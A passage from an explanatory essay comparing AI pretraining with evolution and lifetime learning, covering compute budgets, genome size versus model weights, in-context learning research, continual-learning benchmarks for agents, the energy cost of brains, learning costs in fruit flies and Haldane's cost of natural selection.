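Pope also guessed that OpenAI used less compute in total to tune GPT-4's design and training than it used for the final run. Spending figures allow a partial check. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the resources behind AI, worked from press reports that OpenAI's compute in 2024 cost $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a bill spread over several years, which Epoch AI assumed to be two. That makes the bill $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion. About half a billion of that went to the final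 runs of released models, which is the source of Denain and Wu's 9.6%.

The estimate is rough, but moderate errors would not change the conclusion. GPT-4.5 is the main item whose cost Epoch AI calculates directly, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The highest values in all three ranges give $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the total. If research cost only $1 billion, the total falls to $4 billion and the share of final runs rises to about 12%. The underlying reports rely on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

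The share of spending that went to final runs may differ from their share of operations. But final runs would have used most of OpenAI's operations only if its other R&D got less than about a ninth as many operations per dollar as the final runs did, which seems unlikely. At MiniMax, where final runs took 22.6% of spending, a difference of about three and a half times would be enough, so it is less clear there whether final runs used most of the operations.

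The 2024 spending is evidence against the general picture of developers putting most of their compute into one large run. It does not refute the guess about GPT-4, which OpenAI trained earlier. The other nine-tenths of the spending also covered basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, as well as tuning. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company runs experiments because it wants to know that its algorithm is right before it commits to a long and costly run.

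More recent figures don't separate out the final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and running models for users. In the 2024 estimate, R&D accounted for nearly three-quarters.

A discarded experiment resembles an animal that dies, because in both cases a learner starts from scratch, learns and disappears. In this respect developers are more like evolution than Pope suggests. But engineers can examine a failed run, work out what went wrong and change the next one, whereas selection retains only the effect on who left descendants. A ratio of nine to one is also far below a billion to one. These figures fit Byrnes's comparison fairly well, with research compute corresponding to evolution and the final run to one lifetime, but they also show that research accounts for a major part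 of the total compute.

### Evolution, one lifetime and the largest runs

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used compute estimates for evolution and lifetime learning to forecast when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. In her report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she assumed that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10²⁴ operations over a billion seconds (32 years). For evolution, she estimated that all animal nervous systems together perform about 10²⁵ operations per second and multiplied this by 10¹⁶ seconds, a few hundred million years, to get 10⁴¹ operations.

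Here are her two figures beside some others:

| Process | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime (Cotra) | 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4, the largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| All of OpenAI's chips running for a year | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Brains of human ancestors since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10³³ |
| All animal nervous systems during evolution (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |

The figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. Leading companies no longer publish these figures, and outside guesses for their largest undisclosed runs go a little above 10²⁷. The third row is based on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and on the assumption that each runs at 30% of its peak speed. The fourth is based on an assumed 10,000 breeding adults in each of 240,000 generations, all with modern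 brains and full-length lives.

Grok 4's training took as many operations as 500 of Cotra's lifetimes, but it would have to grow 200 trillion times to match her figure for evolution. At the rate Epoch AI reports for language models since 2020, about fivefold a year, that would take another 20 years, and nobody knows how to power it. A run only 100 times the size of Grok 4's would need some ten gigawatts for 100 days, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

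By this measure, training is much closer to a lifetime than to evolution. This holds even if a brain does 100 times as much computation as Cotra assumed, because a lifetime would still take less computation than Grok 4's training run. But similar totals don't mean similar processes, since a company could also use 10²⁴ operations on random mutation.

The evolution figure is too uncertain to support more precise conclusions, because it depends on which animals are counted, and no measurement can settle that. Most of Cotra's 10⁴¹ comes from tiny animals such as worms, many of which have no living descendants and contributed nothing to the human brain. The fourth row leaves them out and covers only the last 6 million years, which makes it 50 million times smaller.

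Both evolution rows also count only what happens inside living animals, because selection does no additional computing. If training compute corresponds to "the compute of evolution", then it includes everything an enormous number of brains did, both the learning and the thinking that the evolution analogy treats as inference.

### The genome and the weights

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each is one of four letters, or two bits, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of that is repetitive. The largest reported parameter counts for AI models have stayed at about a trillion for three years, according to Stanford HAI (2026), although the leading developers have stopped reporting theirs. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, as much as 2,700 genomes. Compressed to four bits each, they still take up as much as nearly 700.

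This counts against pairing weights with genes. A brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so a model with a trillion weights has a hundredth as many weights as a brain has synapses, but hundreds of times as many as the genome has bases. The genome's size also fits a specification of a learner better than it fits everything the learner comes to know. This comparison favors lifetime learning as the match for pretraining, and unlike the update count, it doesn't depend on a doubtful estimate.

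The rate at which selection can put information into a genome is harder to estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put it at a handful of bits per generation for our ancestors. A simple argument gives a similar number. If half the young in each generation fail to breed, and which half depends only on their genes, selection adds one bit, the equivalent of one yes-or-no choice. If three-quarters fail, it adds two bits. Luck also affects which ones breed, which lowers both figures.

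The geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated a lower figure in 1961. When a variant spreads from one in a million animals to all of them, it narrows a million possibilities to one, which is about 20 bits. In the simplest case, the total number of animals that selection removes along the way is ln(1,000,000) times the population, or about 14 times. If selection can remove a fifth of the population per generation, the spread takes about 70 generations, and the population gains roughly 0.29 bits per generation.

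Sex can raise the limit. The physicist David MacKay analyzed a model in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) in which each of G positions in the genome is either good or bad and the offspring with the most good positions survive. The population gains about one bit per generation without recombination, but can gain on the order of √G bits with it, or about 77,000 bits for G = 6 billion, because selection acts on variation at many positions at once. This overestimates the gain in real animals because the model assumes that every position contributes to fitness separately and that variation exists throughout the genome, whereas most human DNA is the same in nearly everyone.

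Over the 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, Kimura's rate gives about 9 kilobytes, while MacKay's gives more than the whole genome can hold. "A handful of bits" per generation is therefore a reasonable guess within a very wide range, and an argument that depends on the exact rate is weak.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim, probably correctly, that gradient descent learns much more from a thousand batches of text than selection stores in a thousand generations. If training stores one useful bit in each of a trillion weights over 4 million updates, the average is 250,000 bits per update, which is above even MacKay's limit. Nobody knows how many useful bits a weight holds. At a tenth of a bit per weight, the average would be 25,000 bits per update, which is below that limit but still thousands of times more than a handful of bits.

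### Words heard and tokens read

The main reason to doubt that pretraining resembles a childhood, which Amodei raised in his interview with Patel, is that models are trained on far more language than a person hears growing up. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would have heard about a billion by the age of 20, which is an upper limit. A more realistic 15,000 words a day gives 110 million. The 16 trillion tokens in the earlier example are roughly 12 trillion words. That is over 10,000 times the upper limit and about 100,000 times the realistic figure, so no plausible correction to these estimates would close the gap.

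Amodei suggested that evolution helps make up the difference, but the size of the genome limits how it could. The training text takes up about 64 terabytes at four bytes per token, some 85,000 times what the genome can hold, so people can't inherit a substitute for the text itself. They could inherit a better way of learning, or a set of biases about what to notice and expect, since either might fit into a few megabytes. In his exchange with the second critic, Pope concluded that because brains manage without GPT-4's volume of data, there must be designs that learn from far less.

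If other senses count, a person may have had more data than the model. Suppose the eyes send the brain 10 million bits per second. Over 20 years of waking life, that adds up to about 500 terabytes, or eight times the training text. But much of this input is nearly identical from one moment to the next, and people born blind learn to speak and reason without any of it. The raw volume of input is therefore too unreliable a measure to settle how efficiently people learn, and the word count, though reliable, covers only language.

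Even word counts are not directly comparable, because a model and a person learn different things. A large model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, chemistry and medieval history, which no 20-year-old can do. Some of the extra text goes toward that breadth. A fairer test would train a model on only the words that a child hears and check whether it can do what the child can.

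## Whether pretraining builds a second learner that works at inference time

A language model that needed trillions of words of training can pick up a new task from a few hundred words in its prompt. If this is the kind of learning an animal does during its life, then pretraining produced a learner, as evolution did, and inference compute covers both learning and thinking. If the model only recalls and applies what it learned in training, then pretraining looks more like the animal's lifetime.

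*When Context Sticks* (2026) credits the work on GPT-3 with the modern view of in-context learning as an inner process and gradient descent as the outer one. That view leaves open how much the inner process can learn.

### Byrnes's objections

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argued that evolution built a learner that starts with some biases but almost no knowledge. Pretraining would instead have to produce a large store of knowledge and a way to expand it without gradient descent. Byrnes knew of no animal that starts out with both, but he granted that it was possible, since a running copy of an adult brain would have them. He thought GPT-3 had the knowledge but only a limited ability to add to it.

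He gave two reasons to doubt that training would produce both. One is that the more a model already knows, the less it gains from learning. Suppose a training task is to read a biology textbook and answer a quiz. A model can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing biology. Developers can reward knowledge alone by withholding the book, but prior knowledge makes any test of learning easier. This problem didn't arise in evolution because the genome is too small to hold what a person knows.

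Byrnes's other reason is that the core problem of AGI would have to be solved twice. Gradient descent already builds an understanding of the world in the weights, and the model would need a second method, which nobody designed, to build one in its activations. Byrnes expected developers to find it easier to keep running gradient descent while people used the system. He called this the weakest part of his case analysis, and accepted that the evolution analogy would plausibly hold if a model with such a second method appeared.

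Much of a text can't be known in advance, so the point about competition is incomplete. A model predicts the tenth chapter of an unfamiliar novel better if it has learned who the characters are from the first nine. Pretraining scores predictions throughout a text, so it rewards learning, but only learning that improves predictions later in the same document. In most documents, that means picking up names, facts and a style, which is much easier than mastering a new field.

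### Gradient descent inside a small transformer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, tested whether training can produce a second learning method in a simple setting. Each problem had a hidden linear rule that turned ten numbers into one. The network saw ten examples of inputs with their outputs, and had to predict the output for a new input. Every problem used a new random rule, so the weights could never store the answer, and the network could succeed only by learning from the examples.

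The simplest network had a single layer of linear attention, the kind that stores a key and a value for each token. To see what such a layer can do, imagine fitting the rule by ordinary gradient descent, starting from weights of zero and taking one step to reduce the average squared error on N examples. For a new input x, the fitted rule predicts

(η/N) × the sum over all examples of yᵢ(xᵢ · x),

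where η is the step size, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of example i. A linear attention layer computes the same sum if it uses the example inputs as keys and the outputs as values, and compares each key with the new input.

Suppose one example gives 2 for the input (1, 0) and another gives 3 for (0, 1). One gradient step with a step size of 2 produces the weights (2, 3), which predict 5 for the input (1, 1). The attention layer also gets 5, by adding 2 × 1 and 3 × 1, without explicitly computing the weights (2, 3).

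Working out the weights by hand shows only that suitable attention weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a layer from scratch and found that its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. The layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range.

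Networks with two or five layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent, and their behavior matched a variant that also corrects for the curvature of the error. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which uses curvature to reach the answer in fewer steps. This disagreement hardly affects the comparison with evolution, because on either account training produced an algorithm that fits new rules to new data.

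Pretraining can therefore build a second learner that works at inference time when the task is as simple as fitting a linear rule. Von Oswald and colleagues restrict their findings to small transformers and simple regression tasks.

### The dispute over large language models

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the bolder claim that in-context learning in GPT models is implicit fine-tuning. They reported that it behaves like explicit fine-tuning in several respects on real tasks.

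Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, consider the equivalence an "open hypothesis". They point out that the small networks were trained only on the kind of problem used to test them, while language models train on ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built weights would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

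Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders. The model's predictions depended on the order, whereas gradient descent on all eight examples at once gives the same result in any order. This is good evidence that the model wasn't using that algorithm, but it isn't evidence against learning in general, because what a student learns may also depend on the order of the lessons.

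Dherin, Munn and colleagues prove in *Learning without training* (2025) that adding context to a transformer block has exactly the same effect as a small change to the weights of its feedforward part. For example, if a single weight is 2 and the context raises its input from 3 to 4, the output rises from 6 to 8. Leaving the input at 3 and changing the weight to 8/3 would also give 8. So fixed weights alone don't rule out learning. But the proof applies to misleading text as well as useful text, so it doesn't show that the change is an improvement.

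Tests of performance are more informative about that. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) gave examples of linear and nonlinear functions to GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found that their predictions of new values compared well with those of standard statistical methods such as random forests. de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning does mathematically count as learning, although the models rely on prior knowledge and the examples in the prompt. Animals also learn with the help of what they were born with, so relying on prior knowledge doesn't set the models apart. The larger uncertainty is how far a model can get beyond what its training prepared it for.

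### Linear algebra from a textbook

In the discussion under his 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes proposed testing this by training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, along with everything that depends on it. Developers would then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask questions that require building on them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however long it could think.

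He argues that a transformer's layers limit how many consecutive steps it can take. Information moves only upward through the layers, so layer 4 at one word cannot use what layer 7 computed about an earlier word. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If such a chain of ideas is longer than the stack of layers, the model cannot get through it before producing its next word. A person studying the same books does not have this limit because her synapses change as she studies.

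One commenter replied that the model can write down what it has worked out. Those words enter at the bottom layer, so later processing can start from them. The commenter also argued that the stored activity from earlier text can substitute for updated weights, and that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material, which the model again has to understand within a single pass through its layers. Another participant added that each step passes on little information, because the model has to compress a rich internal state into one token.

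The disagreement is about how much a good explanation can shorten a chain of ideas. Byrnes's argument is convincing for a model that has to rebuild every concept from scratch at each word. It is weaker if the model can condense a concept into a few sentences that its lower layers process easily, and then use those sentences instead. Behrouz and colleagues tested a modest version of this by having models translate Manchu and Kalamang from material in the context. But a model trained on text about hundreds of languages has already learned concepts such as the verb, so most of the concepts it needs are familiar even when the language is new.

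### What agents learned from experience in 2026

Several research groups have measured whether AI agents improve over a series of related tasks while their weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of tasks designed around hidden regularities that a model could not know from training. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Its tables have obscure names, and it stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. Agents score higher when they need fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

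A capable model could score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also ran each agent without any memory of earlier tasks. Their measure of learning is

(score with memory − score without) / (highest possible score − score without).

An agent that averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has achieved 25% of the improvement open to it. Some of the results across six kinds of work were:

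| What the agent keeps | Model | Share of possible improvement | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full history, in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| A history that Claude Code condenses when it gets long | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Extracted memories, which Mem0 retrieves | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Its full history, in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
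| A playbook, which ACE updates after each task | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

The agents did better with memory than without it, so they learned something. Keeping everything in context worked about as well as any dedicated memory system, though the margins of error for the top systems overlap. Agents often stuck to wrong early beliefs even after feedback. They learned to predict sales and to map radio channels, but made little progress at poker or at drawing conclusions from epidemiological studies.

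The remaining three-quarters is hard to interpret. Some of that improvement may be out of reach for any learner, and without results for people on the same tasks, we cannot compare the agents with a human newcomer. Asawa and colleagues also did not test any method that changes the weights, and newer models may do better.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) sets 120 tasks from professional work, each with five levels that build on one another. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. These scores are low partly because an agent that fails one level cannot attempt the rest. A system with a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would clear about 46% of the levels and finish 24% of the tasks, even if it learned nothing along the way. The scores therefore measure ability more than learning. Allowing agents to revise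 failed work after feedback raised the share of cleared levels by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but some of that gain comes from having a second try.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) compared learning from experience with learning from instruction. An agent running on Mistral Large succeeded in about 6% of attempts without memory, 10% when it kept its own experience and 17% with instruction. It retained 88% of its successes after learning from experience, compared with 65% after instruction. The effect on these hard tasks was small, but the memory produced a lasting change in the agent's behavior without changing its weights.

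*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the blog Infinite Faculty, argues that models forget less as they get bigger, and that their main weakness is now cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models gain less from earlier tasks than one might expect, and no general recipe exists for carrying what they learn in one context into the next. The essay suggests that the sharp boundary between context and weights may be part of the problem. Synapses have no such boundary because they change over timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. The essay also cautions that a model can reach new insights in mathematics and still learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician would.

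### Learning nested inside evolution

The experiments so far start with a trained model and look for learning inside it. Researchers can also set up both levels deliberately, as DeepMind did with its discovered learning rules. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* describes a more general method, in which the outer process can adjust a network's starting weights as well as its learning rule. The score for a starting point adds up the network's performance at every step of learning, instead of measuring only its final performance. This gives M = L(θ₀) + L(θ₁) + … + L(θ_N₋₁), where θₙ is the weights after n steps of learning and L is how well they perform.

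Grimmer derives this score from a simple model of childhood in which every mistake carries a small risk of death. If the risk is 5%, an animal that makes 10 mistakes while growing up has about a 60% chance of surviving, and one that makes 40 has about a 13% chance, even if both would be equally skilled adults. The logarithm of the chance of survival is the number of mistakes times a constant, so it adds up over a childhood as M does.

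Pretraining has a similar score, because it adds up a model's errors over a whole text. The text corresponds to a lifetime, and the weights to what an animal is born with. Pretraining therefore has the same form as evolutionary meta-learning, with the inner learning happening in the model's activations. But these lifetimes are very short, and the weights can store an enormous amount of knowledge, so a model is under much less pressure than a brain to learn within a lifetime.

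Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, ran an experiment of this type with small networks. Each network inherited its starting weights, trained by gradient descent for a while, and was then scored. The three with the highest scores became parents. Their offspring inherited their parents' weights from before training, with random changes, so nothing a parent learned passed to the next generation.

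In one task, a network had to link items to their attributes, such as a canary to growing, moving, flying and singing. After 4,000 generations of evolution, the inherited weights were no better at the task than random ones before training. But with gradient descent, the evolved network mastered the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 from a random start. Ordinary networks learn to tell plants from animals before they tell birds from fish, while the evolved networks learned to separate the categories at every level at the same time.

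In a second task, the evolved networks balanced a pole for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained networks. Their choices between left and right still matched those of successful networks more often than expected by chance.

Producing the faster learning took a lot of computation. If the population stayed at 100 networks, each trained for 100 passes, the 4,000 generations took 40 million passes. Each later learner that used the result would save 1,449 passes, so it would take about 28,000 of them to save as many passes as the search used.

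In the reviews that the journal eLife published alongside the paper, one reviewer found it implausible that offspring inherit every weight, and wanted a comparison with networks that only alternate short training with random noise, to find out how much selection contributes. This reviewer also thought evolution should prepare networks for a range of tasks instead of one. The other reviewer believed that Midler and Vazquez had rediscovered a method from 2020, and suspected that the results depend heavily on the settings, since networks that trained for 100 passes per generation did badly while 148 passes later proved sufficient. The same reviewer suggested that evolution may only have made the network's internal patterns for all the items more distinct from each other, which would make the task easier without making the network a better learner in general.

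Even with these reservations, the experiment is a clear example of selection improving a network's ability to learn without giving it any visible skill. It only partly models what pretraining might do, because the network learned by ordinary gradient descent, which changed its weights, while a language model in use has to learn without changing its weights.

### What would settle it

Byrnes's linear algebra experiment, with some additions, would be the most direct test. Developers would make three copies of a model trained without linear algebra. One would get textbooks on the subject in its context, with unlimited room for notes. Another would train on the same books by gradient descent. The third would get no books, to check that the subject was missing from the original training text. All three would then work through a long series of problems, with later ones depending on ideas from earlier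 ones.

The problems would need to test more than recall. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes suitable criteria, such as whether a system revises outdated beliefs, combines new facts with old ones and recognizes what it doesn't know. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) adds a way to measure how earlier tasks in machine learning research change where an agent starts, what it tries and how well it finally performs.

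Grimmer proposes a related test in which the outer loop could use as much text as developers liked, but the model would then have to learn an unfamiliar language from no more words than a child hears. If that is 100 million words, they would fill a million-token context more than a hundred times, so a model with fixed weights would have to condense what it read and keep building on the condensed version.

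If the copy with fixed weights kept improving through the series and stayed close to the copy that trained on the books, pretraining would have built a learner, as evolution did. If it stopped improving when it reached ideas that the other copy mastered, language models would still depend on training for much of the kind of learning that animals do during their lives.

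## What animals pay to run, teach and select brains

Learning takes food and time that an animal could have used in other ways. Biologists have measured part of what it takes, along with the energy a brain uses to keep running. They have also estimated how many deaths it takes for natural selection to change a population.

### Energy and delay

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses 20–25% of the body's resting energy. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the brain's share of resting energy is about 8% in monkeys and apes and 3–4% in most mammals. In someone who burns 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest, the brain uses 320 to 400 of them, or roughly 16 to 19 watts. People don't burn more energy at rest than other primates of their size would, so the brain's larger share leaves less for the rest of the body.

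An animal fuels its brain with food, and this energy use affects its reproduction indirectly. A brain that needs a lot of energy may not reduce the animal's number of offspring when food is plentiful, but during a shortage it can determine whether the animal survives or starves.

Delay can directly lower an animal's reproductive success, as when a mouse hesitates under a diving hawk. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence of consistent behavioral differences?* lists lost time and exposure to predators among the drawbacks of gathering information. A general figure for the harm done by an extra second would mean little, because that harm depends on whether a predator is nearby.

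### The energy use of children's brains

Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, estimated how much energy the brain uses from birth to adulthood. They combined scans that measure the uptake of glucose, the brain's main fuel, with scans that measure the brain's size. Earlier estimates had put the brain's share of resting energy at about 87% in newborns and 44% at age five, which suggested that the burden was heaviest at birth. Kuzawa and colleagues found that it peaks in childhood:

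| Brain's share of | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Resting energy, at birth | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Resting energy, at the childhood peak | 66.3% | 65.0% |
| Total daily energy needs, at birth | 35.4% | 38.7% |
| Total daily energy needs, at the childhood peak | 43.3% | 43.8% |

The brain uses the most glucose at about age five, at 167 grams a day in boys and 146 in girls. This provides roughly 630 and 550 kilocalories, about twice what an adult brain uses. Children gain weight most slowly around this age, and their growth speeds up again as the brain's share falls. In Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), Kuzawa argues that children's bodies lack the energy to grow faster while the brain needs so much fuel.

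Brain growth cannot explain the peak, because it is nearly complete by age five. Simon's *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers*, a profile of Kuzawa, attributes the peak to extra synapses that children maintain to support rapid learning. The brain later removes many of these synapses, and experience influences which remain.

Only part of the two-thirds of a child's resting energy that goes to her brain is used for learning, because her brain also has to see, move the body and do everything else an adult brain does. A child's brain uses about 300 kilocalories a day more than an adult's. That difference is a better estimate of the energy used for learning, but it still includes the energy to maintain synapses on a day when she learns nothing.

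Later work supports the timing of the peak more than the trade-off with growth. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) used blood flow to the brain as a stand-in for its energy use in 42 children aged 12 or under. Estimated blood flow peaked at 5.6 years, close to the age of 4.9 at which body mass index was lowest. But after adjusting for age, children with more blood flow to the brain were not thinner than others. This is weak evidence against a trade-off, because the sample was small, each child had only one scan, and body mass index doesn't separate fat from muscle. Still, it leaves the case for a trade-off resting mainly on averages for each age, and many other things also change as children get older.

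If the trade-off is real, the child grows more slowly and her parents have to feed her for longer. As with Zador's slow-starting species, her reproductive success would fall because she would breed later and have more time in which she might die before breeding.

### The price of learning and memory in insects

Fruit flies allow more direct tests because researchers can breed better learners and measure what those flies lose. In the early 2000s, the biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let flies choose between two fruit-flavored surfaces for laying eggs, one of which contained bitter quinine. Several hours later, they offered the same flavors without quinine and favored the offspring of flies that still avoided the previously bitter flavor. After about 15 generations, the selected populations were markedly better at learning which flavor to avoid.

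*Transgenerational loss and recovery of early learning ability in foraging predatory mites* describes how Mery and Kawecki then compared the high-learning flies with low-learning flies from the same base population. When food was scarce, larvae from the high-learning lines competed less well for it. The larvae had nothing to learn in this test, so the disadvantage came from having the ability. Using the ability had a separate disadvantage. In another experiment, females from the high-learning lines laid fewer eggs when they had to keep learning.

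Kawecki and colleagues reported in 2008 that flies selected for learning lived 15% shorter lives than unselected flies. Conversely, young flies from populations selected for long life scored almost 40% lower on a learning test, although the difference disappeared with age. Selection can improve learning quickly, which suggests that wild flies could have evolved to learn better and that the trade-off with lifespan may have prevented it.

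In a 2005 experiment, Mery and Kawecki also measured how forming a single kind of memory affects survival in flies. Flies that learn to avoid an odor in sessions separated by breaks form long-term memory, which requires new proteins. The same training without breaks produces a less stable memory that doesn't require them. Without food or water, flies with long-term memory died sooner, but the less stable memory had no detectable effect on survival. Because both groups were trained, the stress of training alone probably doesn't explain the earlier deaths.

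Starving flies seem to avoid this cost. Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat reported in 2013 that starving flies stop forming long-term memories of odors paired with electric shocks. In fed flies, slow rhythmic activity in two pairs of neurons allows these memories to form, but starved flies lacked this activity. When Plaçais and Preat activated the neurons artificially during training, starved flies formed the memories but survived less well. In the terms used earlier, long-term memory has a price rather than a cap, because starving flies can still form it at the expense of their chance of survival.

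Hunger does not suppress all learning. In *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila*, flies starved for 24 hours were slightly better than fed flies at avoiding a shock-related odor right after training. Three hours of feeding before training removed the difference. Long-term memory of food can even depend on hunger. *Octopamine integrates the status of internal energy supply* tested memories with a cold shock, which erases those that have not yet stabilized. Flies starved for 16 hours lost their memory of food even when the shock came just before the test. After longer starvation, the memory survived a shock at the same point, as long-term memory does. A starving fly has an obvious use for a lasting memory of where food is, which may justify the resources needed to form it.

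The costs also vary between species. *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases* cites evidence linking learning to slower juvenile development in mites and to lower fecundity in guppies and butterflies. But *What are the costs of learning?*, a study of parasitoid wasps, found only modest trade-offs after ten generations of selection for fast learning. The researchers checked the wasps' lifespan, fat reserves, body size and egg production, and earlier work had found no change in their brain size. The wasp results cast some doubt on the idea that cost is the main reason animals don't learn faster.

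In the insects, the harm falls on the learner itself. Laying fewer eggs directly reduces reproductive success, and so does dying as a larva that cannot compete. A shorter adult life matters less directly, since it reduces the number of offspring only if the fly would have bred in the lost days.

### Haldane's cost of natural selection

Selection is different because it requires animals to die. Haldane (1957), in *The Cost of Natural Selection*, calculated how many deaths it takes for one gene variant to replace another. His example was the peppered moth in industrial England. Soot blackened the tree trunks where the moths rest, so birds ate the pale ones and a dark variant spread. The share of conspicuous moths could halve in a single day. Had selection been as strong on ten other independent traits, only one moth in 1,024 would have survived, and the species would presumably have become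 extinct.

Haldane's central result is that the number of deaths hardly depends on how strong selection is, unless it is very strong. Let p be the share of the new variant in a population of N animals with one copy of each gene, and let s be the disadvantage of carrying the old variant. Then in each generation

selective deaths ≈ s(1 − p)N, and the rise in p ≈ sp(1 − p).

Dividing the first by the second gives N/p deaths per unit of rise in p. The strength of selection, s, has canceled out, because weaker selection kills fewer animals per generation but takes more generations. Adding up the deaths as p rises from its starting value p₀ to 1 gives

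total selective deaths ≈ N ln(1/p₀).

For a variant that starts at one in 10,000, the total is about 9.2 times the population. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, which raises the number if a single copy of the new variant has only part of its effect. Haldane found a range from about 10 times the population, when one copy has the full effect, to about 100 times, when one copy has none. He took 30 times as typical. He also counted offspring never born because of lower fertility as deaths.

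Haldane then assumed that selection could lower the average fitness of a population by only about 10% for long periods. In a population of 100,000, one replacement requires 3 million selective deaths, so at 10,000 deaths per generation it takes 300 generations. Two species that differ in 1,000 genes would therefore need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. Haldane thought this agreed with the fossil record, but warned that his conclusions would "probably need drastic revision".

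Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, consider the most important objection to be one by the geneticist Warren Ewens. Haldane compared the average animal with an ideal one that carries every favorable variant now spreading. When many variants are spreading at once, such an animal is unlikely to exist. Ewens used the best animal that a population would really contain. In a population of a million, its fitness is about 4.9 standard deviations above average. If each variant gives an advantage s and one completes its spread every n generations, the standard deviation is √(s/n), relative to an average fitness of 1. Keeping Haldane's limit of 10% gives

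4.9 × √(s/n) = 0.1.

With s = 0.01, n is about 24 generations instead of 300.

This removes Haldane's speed limit, but selection still requires deaths. In two later calculations, Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein derived a limit without using the ideal animal. If each adult leaves k young that survive every other cause of death, selection can remove k − 1 of them without shrinking the population. For animals with one copy of each gene, the shortest interval between replacements is then ln(1/p₀)/ln(k) generations. With p₀ = 1/10,000, the interval is 97 generations for k = 1.1 and about 13 for k = 2.

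The result therefore depends on how many deaths can be selective, and Haldane's 10% was a rough guess. Matheson and colleagues checked that guess with data on 517 genetic lines of thale cress, a small weed, in eight growing conditions. The selective share of deaths ranged from 8.5% to 95%, and was above 10% in most conditions. A plant that produces many seeds in an experimental plot can lose far more of them than a mammal can lose young, so mammals may not evolve as quickly as these figures would allow. In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow report the mathematician William Feller's objection that Haldane ignored changes in population size and may have greatly overestimated how many deaths selection requires.

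Selective deaths need not add to the total number of deaths. Most young moths die in any case, and selection may only affect which ones do. The animals that selection removes bear the loss directly, by leaving fewer offspring. But this cost of selection doesn't favor brains that use less energy, as a food shortage does, because a variant gains no advantage from causing fewer deaths in the population as it spreads. The cost of selection can, however, limit how many improvements a species makes in a given time.

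### How learning can save selection some of its work

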